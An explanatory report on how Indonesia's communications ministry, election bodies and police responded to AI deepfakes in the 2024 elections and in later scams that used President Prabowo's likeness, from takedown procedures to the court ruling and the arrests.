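# How Indonesia's communications ministry responded to AI deepfakes, 2023 to 2026

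## The ministry's powers and preparations before the 2024 campaign

Indonesia's communications ministry can order websites and social media companies to remove content, and it publishes corrections of false claims circulating online. It was called the Ministry of Communication and Information Technology (Kominfo) until October 2024, when it became the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi). Its officials call any false claim in circulation a hoax (*hoaks*), whether or not it was made with AI. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

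Deepfakes became pressing for the ministry in 2023 because Indonesians were due to elect a new president and legislature on 14 February 2024. Two bodies outside the ministry also had authority over the campaign. The General Elections Commission (KPU) runs elections and writes the campaign rules, and the Elections Supervisory Agency (Bawaslu) examines suspected breaches of those rules. Part of the preparation in 2023 was therefore settling which body would do what.

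### How a takedown worked

A takedown, in which a platform removes content at the ministry's order or request, could start in several ways. Since 2018 the ministry has run AIS, a crawler that searches the internet for prohibited material. ANTARA (2023), the state news agency, reported that a team of 100 people worked with the crawler around the clock, looking for terrorism, pornography and gambling as well as false claims. In *Hoaxes and AI* (2023), a partnered article in The Jakarta Post that amounts to the ministry's own account of itself, deputy minister Nezar Patria also described a 24-hour unit called Monitoring Kominfo, in which operators and software monitored social media. It is unclear whether this unit was separate from the AIS team. Members of the public could also report content by email, Twitter or WhatsApp.

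Staff then had to check the content and classify it. For a false claim, they usually traced the source of the pictures or story, then published a short explanation with links, under the label "hoax" or "disinformation". Kominfo's *Isu Hoaks Pemilu* (2023), a running list of election hoaxes, includes examples of both. The ministry applied the label "hoax" to a TikTok account that offered cash in the name of the presidential candidate Ganjar Pranowo. It applied "disinformation" to a video that supposedly showed Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the mayor of Surakarta, accidentally playing pornography during a presentation. The footage was from 2018 and showed a university lecturer in Taiwan. Many of the entries for October 2023 describe similarly simple fakes, in which old pictures were given a new caption or a narrator read out an unrelated article. The ministry often took its corrections from newspaper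 fact-checkers.

Nezar said that when the accuracy or legality of content was disputed, the ministry consulted the parties concerned and removed the content if there was a legal decision against it. Content on the ministry's "negative list" triggered action automatically.

The next step was an order to the platform, with a deadline of 48 hours ("2x24 hours"), according to Yuniar A. in *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*. As written, the ministry's regulation was stricter. Human Rights Watch (2021) put the general limit at 24 hours from notification, after which regulators could block or fine the service. The Asia Internet Coalition, an industry group, said in its submission *Masukan Industri terkait Peraturan Menteri Kominfo No. 5/2020* (2021) that urgent content had to be removed within four hours, and that fines followed if a platform did not act after three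 letters.

Platforms complied with many of these requests, but far from all. On 27 October 2023 the minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, said the ministry had submitted 526 items of election hoax content for takedown and had followed up on 378 of them, or 72 percent. VOI's *Facebook Becomes Social Media With The Most Hoax Issues* (2023) reported that Facebook accounted for 455 of the submissions and 332 of the removals. Budi gave no figure for how long removals took, though for a viral video the speed of removal matters about as much as the removal itself.

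In the last step, Kominfo worked with the cybercrime directorate of the National Police, which could ask the ministry for information. Removing content did not automatically lead to a prosecution. Yuniar A. explains that the law treated hoaxes as complaint offences, so the authorities could prosecute only if someone reported a crime or a loss.

### The legal basis

No Indonesian rule dealt specifically with deepfakes. Usman Kansong, the ministry's director general for public information, argued in mid-2023 that existing law was enough for the time being. Adam, writing for the technology magazine InfoKomputer, quoted him listing the electronic information and transactions law (then under revision), Government Regulation 71 of 2019, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 and the criminal code. Usman invited the public to report cloned voices and swapped faces under these rules.

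The 2020 regulation mattered most in practice. It implements the 2019 one, as Komdigi notes, and obliges private platforms to cut off access to prohibited information. Its definition of electronic information, in Kominfo's *Penyelenggara Sistem Elektronik Lingkup Privat*, includes writing, sound and images, so platforms had to block a deepfake if its content was prohibited. Prohibited content included material that disturbs the public (*meresahkan masyarakat*), and the Asia Internet Coalition objected that this phrase was vague enough to allow arbitrary enforcement. Because the phrase was so broad, officials in 2023 could act against an AI fake without waiting for a new rule, but the regulation gave them no test for telling a harmful fake from a parody.

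The regulation also put the burden on platforms. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that hosts users' posts could escape liability for prohibited content if it took preventive steps, ran a complaints mechanism, removed the content and gave the authorities information about the uploader. To pursue the person who made the fake, the ministry had to rely on criminal provisions. Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta's *What is Deepfake?* (2023) cites Article 28(1) of the electronic information law, under which false information that causes consumers a loss in electronic transactions is punishable by up to six years in prison, a fine of up to one billion rupiah, or both. That wording covers a scam much more clearly than a faked speech.

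### How many hoaxes

*Hoaxes and AI* gives the best-known figure for the period, up to 11,800 hoax reports in the first eight months of 2023, 772 of them about the election. The larger number is almost certainly a running total mistaken for an eight-month count. ANTARA reported that the ministry's AIS team found 710 hoaxes from January to May 2023, and 11,642 since August 2018. Databoks' *Top Health Hoaxes Found Through June 2023* (2023) added June's 117, for a total of 11,759. These figures put the number of hoaxes found in the first half of 2023 at 827.

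The 772 is harder to explain. The Jakarta Post's *2024 election* (2023), a sponsored article about Bawaslu, reproduces the ministry's monthly counts of election hoaxes, which total 57 for January to August 2023. The 772 may count copies and the 57 distinct claims, since the ministry kept both kinds of tally. The 526 items it submitted by late October, for example, corresponded to about a hundred claims. For January to October 2023, ANTARA (2023) quoted Budi as saying there were 98 election hoaxes, while VOI quoted him as saying 91. Both reports gave ten for the whole of 2022, so the count clearly rose.

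Nezar thought hoaxes were spreading less intensely than before the 2014 and 2019 elections. The ministry's own counts do little to support this. It recorded 53 hoaxes in October 2018, six months before the 2019 vote, and 117 in June 2023, eight months before the 2024 vote. However, AIS was in its first year in 2018 and may have caught a smaller share of hoaxes then. The ministry sorted hoaxes by subject, such as health, government, fraud and politics, and had no category for AI, so deepfakes can't be counted separately in these figures.

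### The arrangements with KPU and Bawaslu

In August 2023 Kominfo and Bawaslu formed a task force to monitor campaigning on social media. ANTARA (2023) reported that Meta, Twitter and Google had promised their support, and that task force members could report violations directly to the companies' representatives. Puadi, a member of Bawaslu, said Bawaslu would examine content that might break the rules, including content that a candidate had complained about. If it found a breach, it would recommend that the ministry take the content down or close the account. VOI's *Kominfo Bersama Bawaslu Forms Task Force To Supervise Campaigns In Digital Spaces* traces the plan to an earlier cooperation agreement between the two bodies. Under KPU Regulation 15 of 2023, each election participant could campaign through at most 20 accounts on each type of platform and had to register them with KPU first.

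None of these bodies could have policed the online campaign alone. Bawaslu could decide that a post broke the campaign rules, but it had to ask the ministry to get the post removed. It was also short of people. Ronald Manoach, an expert on its staff, told a meeting in January 2024 that Bawaslu worked with Kominfo and the national cyber agency, BSSN, because it could not cover social media 24 hours a day. Kominfo had the crawler and the power over platforms, but it lacked the authority to rule on campaign conduct. Contested claims about candidates fell in the grey area where, by Nezar's account, the ministry wanted a decision to act on. KPU's register covered only the accounts that campaign teams chose to declare, so it left out anonymous accounts that might post face-swapped videos.

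Bawaslu also set up a wider forum under a memorandum with a coalition of nineteen civil society organisations and one individual campaigner. The forum gave the coalition, Kominfo, BSSN and the social media platforms a single channel of communication. Kominfo and BSSN staff sat at a monitoring desk in Bawaslu's offices. Bawaslu's other partnerships included an agreement with TikTok in September 2023 and another task force with the broadcasting commission and the Press Council. Bawaslu's chairman, Rahmat Bagja, said in the sponsored Jakarta Post article that he hoped this task force would make fake news easier to filter out.

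The civil society partners were less satisfied. Koalisi Masyarakat Sipil Lawan Disinformasi Pemilu's *Melindungi Pemilih dari Disinformasi, Kolaborasi Multipihak Belum Efektif* (2024) concluded that the forum lacked effective coordination because each party still monitored and handled hoaxes on its own. The coalition wanted Bawaslu to take a more active lead. It had an interest in making this criticism, but one detail strongly supports it. After a joint meeting on 31 January 2024, two weeks before the vote, the coalition was still recommending that the parties create a shared worksheet for logging election hoaxes.

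### The president's Mandarin speech

By late 2023 Indonesians had been making AI imitations of President Joko Widodo's voice for months. The Star's *Jokowi deepfakes?* (2023) described an AI version of him singing the pop hit "Asmalibrasi" that drew more than five million views after a Twitter user posted it in April. Nastier deepfakes had also appeared, including one in July 2022 that seemed to show Anies Baswedan, later a presidential candidate, supporting a charity worker accused of embezzlement.

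In October 2023, a video in which the president appeared to give a speech in fluent Mandarin spread across several platforms. The video was sensitive because hoaxes around the 2019 election had accused him of being ethnic Chinese and a communist. On 26 October, Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the ministry's director general for informatics applications, called it misleading. Ministry staff had matched its footage to a recording the US-Indonesia Society posted on YouTube in November 2015 (Lahur, 2023, *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake*). That day's hoax list, carried in Diskominfo Jateng's *Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023), included the same finding under the label "disinformation", with links to the original and advice to rely on government websites and credible media.

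Semuel said only that the editing "allegedly" used deepfake technology, a fair caution since the ministry had no tool for identifying deepfakes. It handled the video as it would a recycled photograph, by finding the source. That worked because whoever made the video had used public footage of a well-known event. A fake with no original to find would have been much harder to rebut this way.

According to Lahur, Semuel said the president had spoken Indonesian in the 2015 recording, whereas according to the Surakarta university article he spoke English. The rebuttal holds either way, but repeated mistakes of this kind could weaken public trust in the ministry's corrections.

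The ministry responded mainly with publicity. Neither Semuel's reported remarks nor the hoax list entry mentions an order to remove the video. A week later VOI quoted Budi describing deepfakes as an "extraordinary sophistication of hoaxes" and asking journalists to help counter them. Nezar was still using the video as an example on 5 December. VOI reported him saying that the president had later appeared speaking fluent Arabic as well. He also announced that the ministry would soon publish guidance on AI ethics.

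### The December circular letter

Budi signed the guidance on 19 December 2023, eight weeks before the vote (Susanto, 2023, *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry*). It was a circular letter, Number 9 of 2023 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* describes it as a general guide for companies in business class 62015, the official code for AI programming, and for public and private electronic systems. It was not written mainly for people making fake videos at home, although Nezar had said that ordinary people could refer to it too.

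InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* printed the letter's provisions, which begin with nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development and environment, and intellectual property. Credibility and accountability is the value most relevant to deepfakes. It requires that information produced with AI be trustworthy and that someone be able to answer for it when it is released to the public, a standard that a faked speech fails.

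The rest of the letter covers practice and responsibilities. Under its provisions, government, operators and users should all watch for unlawful uses of AI. Operators should prevent racism and other harm to people, plan for risks and crises, and keep AI from making policy or taking decisions on humanitarian matters. Developers should share information about their technology to prevent harm to users or the public. The provisions do not mention deepfakes or elections, and they do not require labels on AI-made content. Usman did cite the watermarks that Google and others had introduced as an example for companies to follow.

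The letter carried no penalties. Budi said that it was not legally binding and that AI remained subject to existing law, including the electronic information law and the law on personal data. Nandini, who drafts regulations in the ministry's legal bureau, later explained the bureau's reasoning in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*. A circular letter stands outside Indonesia's formal hierarchy of legislation and cannot replace a binding rule, but the ministry could issue one quickly to fill the gap while slower legislation was prepared. Budi called the letter a bridge towards a full law on AI, which would have to go through parliament. During the campaign, the ministry's power to have deepfakes removed still came from the 2020 platform regulation.

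## AI content in the 2024 campaign and the official response

The ministry issued its circular letter three weeks into the official campaign, which ran from 28 November 2023 to 10 February 2024. The presidential candidates were Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister, with Gibran as his running mate; Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta; and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java. All three camps used AI in some form. According to Chen's *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*, Anies's campaign ran a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about his policies. Ganjar's party had a chatbot too, and used AI pictures made by supporters. Observers told Chen that official party campaigns had featured dozens of deepfakes.

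### The Suharto video

On 7 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a three-minute video on X that used AI to clone the face and voice of former president Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 32 years until 1998 and died in 2008. The cloned Suharto introduces himself as the country's second president and invites viewers to elect Golkar's candidates. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*, citing an Indonesian news report, attributed the video to the party. Golkar had no presidential candidate and backed Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law.

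The video drew 4.2 million views in five days, according to *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (Baharudin, 2024). Chen later reported more than 4.7 million views on X alone, with copies on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube.

Erwin wrote in his caption that the video was made with AI to remind people how much their votes mattered. News sites and prime-time television bulletins soon explained that it was not a real recording. Some critics on X called it a lie, but the more common complaint in the press reports was that it was immoral to make a dead dictator campaign for a party.

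The ministry seems to have issued only warnings. Chen reports that it put out advisories after several AI videos went viral, telling technology companies and voters to be careful of deepfakes. BenarNews mentions no step by the ministry beyond the December circular letter. Neither reports a request to remove the video, which seems to have stayed online, since Chen's later article gives a higher view count. An official may have contacted X privately, but a removal order against one of the country's largest parties, five weeks before a vote, would probably have made the news.

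The ministry had reasons to hold back. Its usual label, "hoax", did not fit well when the original post admitted that the video was artificial. The 2020 platform regulation allowed it to act against material that disturbs the public, but using such a vague ground against a party's election message would have drawn the ministry into judging campaign conduct, which was Bawaslu's job. Bawaslu had few rules to apply. KPU's guidelines for online campaigning prohibited hate speech, defamation and false information, but KPU had no rules on AI. Jeirry Sumampow, coordinator of the Indonesian Voters Committee, told BenarNews that someone needed to settle whether campaigns could use moving, talking images and people who had died.

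### Cartoons and AI-generated children

The most widely seen AI material of the campaign was probably the cartoon version of Prabowo. His team used image and video generators to draw him and Gibran as chubby, cute youngsters, and put the pictures on billboards, shirts and stickers and in television advertisements. *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu* (Hadi and Gandryani, 2025) lists Midjourney, Leonardo AI, Microsoft Bing and Pika Labs among the tools. The cartoons replaced the stern former general of his earlier campaigns with a figure Indonesians called *gemoy*, meaning cute. The makeover was aimed at Indonesians aged 40 and under, who made up more than half of the electorate.

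Hadi and Gandryani think the images contributed to Prabowo's victory. They cite about 19 billion TikTok views for #Prabowo, but that total covers everything posted under the hashtag, so it doesn't measure the cartoon's contribution.

The cartoon was not a deepfake in the usual sense, because nobody could mistake it for a recording. A television advertisement by Prabowo's side was more troublesome because it showed AI-generated children, which critics called a way around the rule that bars children from appearing in political campaigns. After watchdog groups objected, Budisatrio Djiwandono, a spokesman for Prabowo's party, Gerindra, said the technology was so advanced that he could understand why some people thought the children were real. His reply answered the charge of using real children, but not the question of whether the rule exists only to protect child actors or also to keep children's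 appeal out of politics. Artificial children would undermine that second purpose as much as real ones.

Chen reports no action by the ministry, KPU or Bawaslu over either the cartoon or the advertisement. This is unsurprising for the ministry, since neither contained a false claim that it could trace and correct. The advertisement fell to the election bodies, which had a rule about children but none about AI-generated children.

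### The forged recording and the Arabic speech

Other fakes were meant to be believed, including a video that circulated in January 2024 with an audio recording in which Surya Paloh, chairman of the National Democratic Party and a backer of Anies, seemed to scold Anies. Burhanuddin Muhtadi and Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore thought it was meant to make Anies look like Paloh's puppet (*Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, 2024). Anies responded at a rally later that month by telling supporters to be critical, because AI could now produce realistic sound and pictures.

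A second clip worked in Prabowo's favour by showing him giving a speech in Arabic, which would appeal to Muslim voters. This clip is different from the one of an Arabic speech attributed to President Widodo, which Nezar had mentioned in December. Forged endorsements also circulated. *Penggunaan Deepfake Terkait Penyebaran Isu Hoaks Pada Masa Kampanye Pemilu 2024* (Silalahi, Natassya and Evelina, 2024) describes a TikTok video in which the politician Sandiaga Uno appeared to endorse a legislative candidate.

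Usman, the director general, later named the Paloh and Anies material as examples of misuse. He told Yuniar A. that deepfakes in Indonesia mostly used real people's faces and similar voices, but that the words did not match the person's character. Checking for that mismatch is a reasonable first test for a viewer, but a mismatch is weak evidence for a public correction. The test works worst on a fake that confirms what people already suspect, as a recording of a party boss scolding his candidate might.

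The Paloh recording was also harder for the ministry to handle than the president's Mandarin speech. Staff had exposed the Mandarin video by finding the public footage behind it. An invented conversation may have no original, so the best evidence is a denial from the people involved or a forensic analysis of the sound. Usman said the ministry had no specific technology to identify deepfakes. He said it was encouraging technology makers to prevent them and had met all the social media platforms before the election to ask for more vigilance.

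In his published remarks, he did not order the removal of the Paloh recording or the Arabic speech. Copies of either may still be among the election hoaxes the ministry had taken down, since its totals do not list deepfakes separately. KPU's existing ban on false information and defamation fitted the Paloh recording better than the Suharto video. But Bawaslu would have needed to know who was behind the fake to enforce the ban against a campaign.

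### The removal figures

During the campaign, the ministry kept to its usual steps against election hoaxes, publishing corrections and having platforms remove the content, as Budi confirmed in Antara's *Dua langkah Kemenkominfo tangani hoaks Pemilu 2024 di ruang digital* (2024). Yuniar A. reported after the vote that the ministry had counted 3,235 election-related hoaxes on social media and search engines since 17 July 2023, of which 1,971, or 61 percent, had been taken down.

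The totals cover every kind of false claim, not only deepfakes, and they count copies of the same claim separately. In January the ministry had reported 203 hoaxes that appeared in 2,882 items, about 14 per hoax, and said it had followed up 1,399 of the items for takedown. Silalahi and colleagues, who give these figures, also list the most common subjects, most of which concern supposed endorsements, statements by candidates or the running of the election. The list includes manipulated pictures of endorsements but has no category for AI.

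Based on the two sets of totals, the ministry appears to have caught up somewhat in the last weeks. The number of items rose by 353 after the January count, while the number removed was 572 higher than the number followed up in January. Some of the later removals must have been of older items, unless the ministry changed how it counted. Even so, about 1,260 items were still online or had an outcome the ministry did not report. The totals also do not measure how many people saw an item before it was removed.

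### The critics' case

The sharpest public criticism came from Tim Advokasi Peduli Pemilu (TAPP), an election advocacy group in Jakarta. Its spokesman, Gugum Ridho Putra, told Chen that "the government is still not aware of the dangers of deepfakes". He told BenarNews that the Suharto video showed how AI could become a tool for unlimited propaganda if nobody regulated it.

Gugum's first charge is hard to sustain as he put it. By then the ministry had publicly debunked the Mandarin speech, issued a letter on AI ethics and warned voters about deepfakes. Officials knew of the danger and had chosen to respond with advice and existing law. His second point, that this left campaigns free to do much as they liked, is better supported, because the ministry's advisories did not require Golkar or Prabowo's team to change what they were doing.

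Perludem, the Association for Elections and Democracy, made a more specific proposal. Its researcher Nurul Amalia said the group had suggested that KPU and Bawaslu jointly write rules for social media campaigning, including a disclaimer on anything made with AI. Such a rule would have covered the AI-generated children and given Bawaslu something definite to check. It would have done less about the Suharto video, which already carried a disclosure in its caption, but a caption can get lost when others repost a video, so a mark inside the picture would have been more useful. People who forge recordings of their opponents would presumably ignore the rule.

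Silalahi and colleagues, writing in a journal published by Bawaslu's Riau Islands office, argue that the government only took down hoaxes and ignored deepfakes. They want the election law to ban deepfakes during campaigns. They overstate the division between the two, since the ministry treated a deceptive deepfake as one kind of hoax. Their criticism does fit deepfakes whose makers admit to using AI, because the ministry's procedure began with a false claim and these deepfakes contain none. A full ban would cover them, but it would also prohibit satire and harmless uses.

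The officials said responsibility had to be shared. Usman said no single technology could detect hoaxes with complete accuracy, so the ministry also relied on reports from the public. Not every outside observer wanted faster action. BenarNews quoted Wasisto Raharjo Djati, who studies politics at a state research agency, saying the use of AI in the campaign was "still reasonable", though he too thought special regulations would be necessary in future.

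Hadi and Gandryani later concluded that KPU and Bawaslu had difficulty dealing with misuse because the 2017 election law had no AI provision. That explains the inaction over the cartoon and the Suharto video fairly well, but less about the forgeries, which existing bans on false information already covered.

### How many voters believed the fakes

The best evidence on how voters received these fakes comes from a survey that ISEAS ran with the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample in 34 provinces from 17 to 27 November 2023, before the official campaign, and again from 2 to 9 February 2024, near its end. They interviewed 1,919 people in both rounds. In the second, they showed respondents the Paloh clip and the Arabic speech, then asked whether they had come across each one before and whether they thought the event in it had really happened.

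| Clip | Had seen or heard it | Believed it | Doubted it | Didn't know or gave no answer on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

More respondents believed the Arabic speech than had come across it before, so at least close to a tenth of them believed it when they first saw it in the interview. Most people doubted both clips. But an interviewer's question about whether something really happened may make people suspicious, and they might have been more likely to believe the same clip if a friend had forwarded it.

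Belief partly followed political preference. In the first round, respondents had rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Muhtadi and Wihardja used these ratings to predict belief in February, adjusting for age, gender, income, education and religion. The more likely respondents were to vote for Anies, the less likely they were to believe that Paloh had scolded him. Those who leaned towards Anies or Ganjar were also less likely to believe the Arabic speech, but this result was much weaker. It was significant only at the 85 percent level and disappeared when the researchers accounted for TikTok use. Leaning towards Prabowo did not predict belief in the speech.

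The pattern became stronger when the researchers used the February ratings instead. Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have come across both clips and to believe the Arabic speech. The researchers present this as a check on the main result, but it measures preference and belief in the same week, so a clip could have changed the preference as easily as the preference shaped the belief. The two rounds of interviews had solved that problem.

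The researchers found that partisan differences in belief were even more evident for claims spread by ordinary means than for AI fakes. For example, 48 percent of respondents had heard the claim that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Gibran stand, and 31 percent believed it. Anies's supporters were more likely to believe it, and Prabowo's were less likely.

These findings do not measure an effect on votes. The study examines how preference influenced belief, but it does not compare changes of mind between people who had come across a clip and those who had not. A clip could also shift votes without being widely believed, by keeping a damaging subject in the news. The heading "Low Exposure, Low Impact" in the paper is therefore stronger than its figures support. The interviewers also did not show the Suharto video, which had millions of views and was openly acknowledged as AI-made.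 For that video, the question would have been whether it influenced people who knew it was artificial.

### The Constitutional Court case

Gugum also petitioned the Constitutional Court as an individual voter. The court dates his petition, case 166/PUU-XXI/2023, to 27 November 2023, so it predates the Suharto video. The 2017 election law defines campaigning as persuading voters by offering a vision, mission, programme or "self-image" (*citra diri*). Gugum asked the court to exclude from "self-image" photographs and voices excessively altered with AI or other digital tools. For campaign materials, he asked for a ban on digital manipulation or, failing that, a legible label.

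The government argued that using AI was allowed as long as no law prohibited it. Bawaslu said that by 6 February 2024, eight days before the vote, it had handled no case about AI and self-image. By then, the Suharto video was a month old and the Prabowo cartoons had been circulating for some time.

On 2 January 2025, too late for either 2024 election, the Constitutional Court of Indonesia ruled that candidates' pictures must be original, recent and not "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI (*Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, 2025). The judges reasoned that false information makes it harder for voters to choose well, and so conflicts with the constitutional rights to information and to honest elections.

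The ruling covers photographs and images of election participants but leaves out voices, which Gugum had included. It would not apply to the Paloh recording, or to the Suharto video, whose subject was not a candidate. The court did not say how much editing is excessive. It also declined to require labels and left the matter to lawmakers, because requiring them would have meant writing a new rule. The decision gave the ministry no new power or duty.

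Kunto Adi Wibowo, a scholar of political communication at Padjadjaran University, expected the Constitutional Court's ruling on AI in campaigning to end the AI *gemoy* style (Antara's *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI*). He may be right, but KPU and Bawaslu would first have to decide whether an obvious cartoon counts as a manipulated picture of a candidate or just a drawing.

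### The regional elections of November 2024

Indonesians voted again in November 2024, for governors, regents and mayors, while the case was still pending. In June, Usman had asked platforms to develop technology, such as watermarks, to help identify deepfakes faster, and Bawaslu was preparing guidelines on preventing hoaxes, according to Rumah Pemilu's *The Parties have Prepared a Number of Steps to Handle Hoaxes* (2024). Authentication soon proved difficult again in Central Java, where a short video appeared to show Prabowo, by then president, endorsing Ahmad Luthfi and Taj Yasin for governor and deputy governor. Nefi P (2024) reported on 11 November in *Bawaslu probes Prabowo's alleged endorsement of Central Java election candidate* that the provincial Bawaslu was checking the voice in the video and asking KPU to verify the account that had posted it.

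## Scams using President Prabowo's likeness, late 2024 to 2025

Prabowo took office in October 2024, and by November fraudsters were using deepfakes of him to promise people government aid. Police had warned of similar fraud in January 2024, when Wahyu Widada, head of their criminal investigation agency, said that fraudsters were faking faces and voices to ask for money transfers, according to CSIRT Jogjaprov (2026), the Yogyakarta provincial government's computer security team. Kominfo's warnings in that period were mostly about politics. The team also reports that Semuel, the director general who debunked the Mandarin speech, said in November 2023 that deepfakes could influence public perception and damage democracy.

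### How the fraud worked

The best-known clip appeared on Instagram in November 2024. Prabowo, in a black hat and shirt, seemed to ask viewers which of them had not yet received aid from him and what they needed. According to *Indonesians swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes*, a report by La Batu and Adhi for the news agency AFP, viewers who wanted the aid had to contact a WhatsApp number. The person who answered asked for an "administrative fee" of 250,000 to one million rupiah ($15 to $60) to release the money, but the aid never came.

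The account that posted the clip had dozens of similar videos of other well-known people, including Vice President Gibran. The offer was plausible because the Indonesian government does pay social assistance, and a new president might well announce more. The fee also looked small beside the reward. One video promised 50 million rupiah, according to a Kompas headline, so even a fee of one million would have been only 2 percent of the expected payment.

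AFP interviewed Aryani, a 56-year-old woman who fell for a similar scam. She paid 200,000 rupiah after seeing a deepfake of a prominent businessman rather than Prabowo. She said the fraudsters also made video calls to her, "as if I were talking directly to them". It is unclear whether they used a deepfake during the calls or only to attract her. Aryani said she had needed money but was asked to send it instead.

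### The two arrests

Police arrested two suspects in separate cases in early 2025, identifying them only by their initials, AMA and JS. Later reports often merged the two cases.

Officers arrested AMA in Bumi Nabung Ilir, a village in Lampung province on Sumatra, according to the Indonesian National Police report *Police Arrest Suspect for Scamming Public via Deepfake* (2025). Brigadier General Himawan Bayu Aji, the police cybercrime director, announced the arrest a week later. He said AMA had used AI to create videos of officials promoting fake aid programmes and had defrauded people over the previous four months. Officers seized phones, identity cards and bank account details, according to the police report *INP Arrests Suspect Behind Deepfake Scams Impersonating Officials* (2025).

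AMA may not have made the videos alone, or at all. The OECD's *Indonesian Police Arrest Fraudster Using AI Deepfake to Impersonate Officials*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists press reports, from the same week, in which police described a syndicate. According to a Kompas headline, the person who made the Prabowo video was still at large. Several reports dated the operation to 2020, four years before Prabowo became president, so it presumably used a different story at first.

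JS used deepfakes that other people had posted instead of making his own. According to the Indonesian National Police's *Deep Fake Scammers with Profit of IDR 65 Million Arrested* (2025), he searched Instagram for "prabowo give away", downloaded videos, and uploaded them with captions and a phone number to his own account, @indoberbagi2025, which had 9,399 followers. The videos showed Prabowo and the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati. JS told police he had been doing this since 2024. The largest numbers of his victims were in East Java, Central Java and Papua, far from where he was working.

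Himawan said the two men used very similar methods, but when he announced the second arrest, investigators had not yet established whether the two belonged to the same network (Indonesia Sentinel, 2025).

| | AMA, aged 29 | JS, aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 16 January 2025, Central Lampung | 4 February 2025, Pringsewu, Lampung |
| Announcement | 23 January 2025 | 7 February 2025 |
| Victims | 11, in various parts of Indonesia | About 100, in 20 provinces |
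| Sum taken | About 30 million rupiah | About 65 million rupiah |
| Average per victim | About 2.7 million rupiah | About 650,000 rupiah |
| Outcome | Almost certainly convicted | Unclear |

AMA's victims lost, on average, nearly three times the highest fee that AFP reported, which suggests that they often paid more than once, though some of the fees may have been larger. The average loss among JS's victims is consistent with a single payment.

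Accounts that merge the two cases make the January one look much bigger than it was. In a legal column, Abidin (2025) attributed hundreds of victims in 20 provinces to AMA, but the 20 provinces were part of JS's case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 959* puts both arrests in February. AFP may have added to the confusion by mentioning a second detained person without a date and saying police had not disclosed how much that scam raised. That person was probably AMA, in which case police had already announced the sum in January.

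### The prosecutions

By late April 2025 police had passed both cases to prosecutors, AMA's to the office in Central Lampung and JS's to the Attorney General's Office (the Indonesian National Police's *INP Transfer Deepfake Fraud Case to Prosecutors*, 2025). Both men faced charges under the electronic information law and the criminal code, but police did not use Article 28(1) of the electronic information law, which covers false information that harms consumers. For JS they cited Article 35, which prohibits manipulating electronic information so that it appears authentic, the penalties in Article 51(1), and Article 378 of the criminal code, on fraud. Abidin gives the maximum penalty under the electronic information law in AMA's case as 12 years in prison and a fine of 12 billion rupiah, twice the prison term and twelve times the fine under Article 28(1).

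In April the police accused both suspects of creating the videos, which conflicts with the police's own account in February of how JS got his. The difference could matter in court, because a defence lawyer might argue that reposting a stranger's deepfake with a phone number does not count as manipulating it. The fraud charge avoids this problem, because deceiving people out of their money is a crime regardless of who made the video.

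A court in Central Lampung later convicted a defendant who had used deepfakes of state officials to offer aid money. *Pertimbangan Hukum Hakim terhadap Pelaku Pengguna Manipulasi Informasi Elektronik* (Nasution and Annisa, 2026), a summary of a student thesis on the verdict, does not name the defendant, but the place, year and facts match AMA's case. The judges found that the defendant had violated Article 35 by deliberately manipulating electronic information. They treated the harm to the public and the misuse of technology as aggravating factors, and the defendant's confession, polite behaviour in court and clean record as mitigating factors. The summary does not give the length of the sentence.

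Nasution and Annisa want a specific rule on deepfakes. Article 35 does not mention them, so they think the judges had to stretch its meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that a criminal law must define the offence in advance. Their concern seems stronger for harmless or ambiguous deepfakes than for this one, since a forged video of the president offering money is a fairly plain example of manipulated information made to look authentic. For fraud, at least, the conviction supports Usman's 2023 position that existing law was enough for the time being.

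### What Komdigi did

The ministry's clearest documented role was in joint online patrols with the police. On the day he announced AMA's arrest, Himawan said that his directorate and Komdigi were searching for deepfakes together, and that the patrols had found videos made from footage of speeches by Prabowo, Gibran and other public figures. ANTARA reported that a patrol led to AMA's arrest, but did not say whether ministry staff or police officers first noticed the videos.

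Himawan also said his team was advising the ministry on digital literacy, such as how to help people tell true information from false. Public education had been Kominfo's main response to deepfakes during the election. Himawan gave a political reason for the work as well, warning that if the videos continued, they could turn public opinion against Prabowo and his administration.

ANTARA carried a public warning from Nezar, who was still deputy minister, about AI-driven scams, including deepfakes. He said copyright law could be used against AI-related crime, in addition to the laws officials had cited in 2023. In VOI's *Deepfake Losses Reach IDR 700 Billion*, he said Komdigi was working with law enforcement against cybercriminals. He also called it unethical to publish AI videos without saying that AI had made them.

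There is no clear record of Komdigi labelling a particular Prabowo aid video as a hoax or asking a platform to remove it. Neither the police statements nor AFP's report mentions either step. The ministry may still have acted, because officials can send requests to platforms without announcing them, and an entry in its long hoax lists could be missed.

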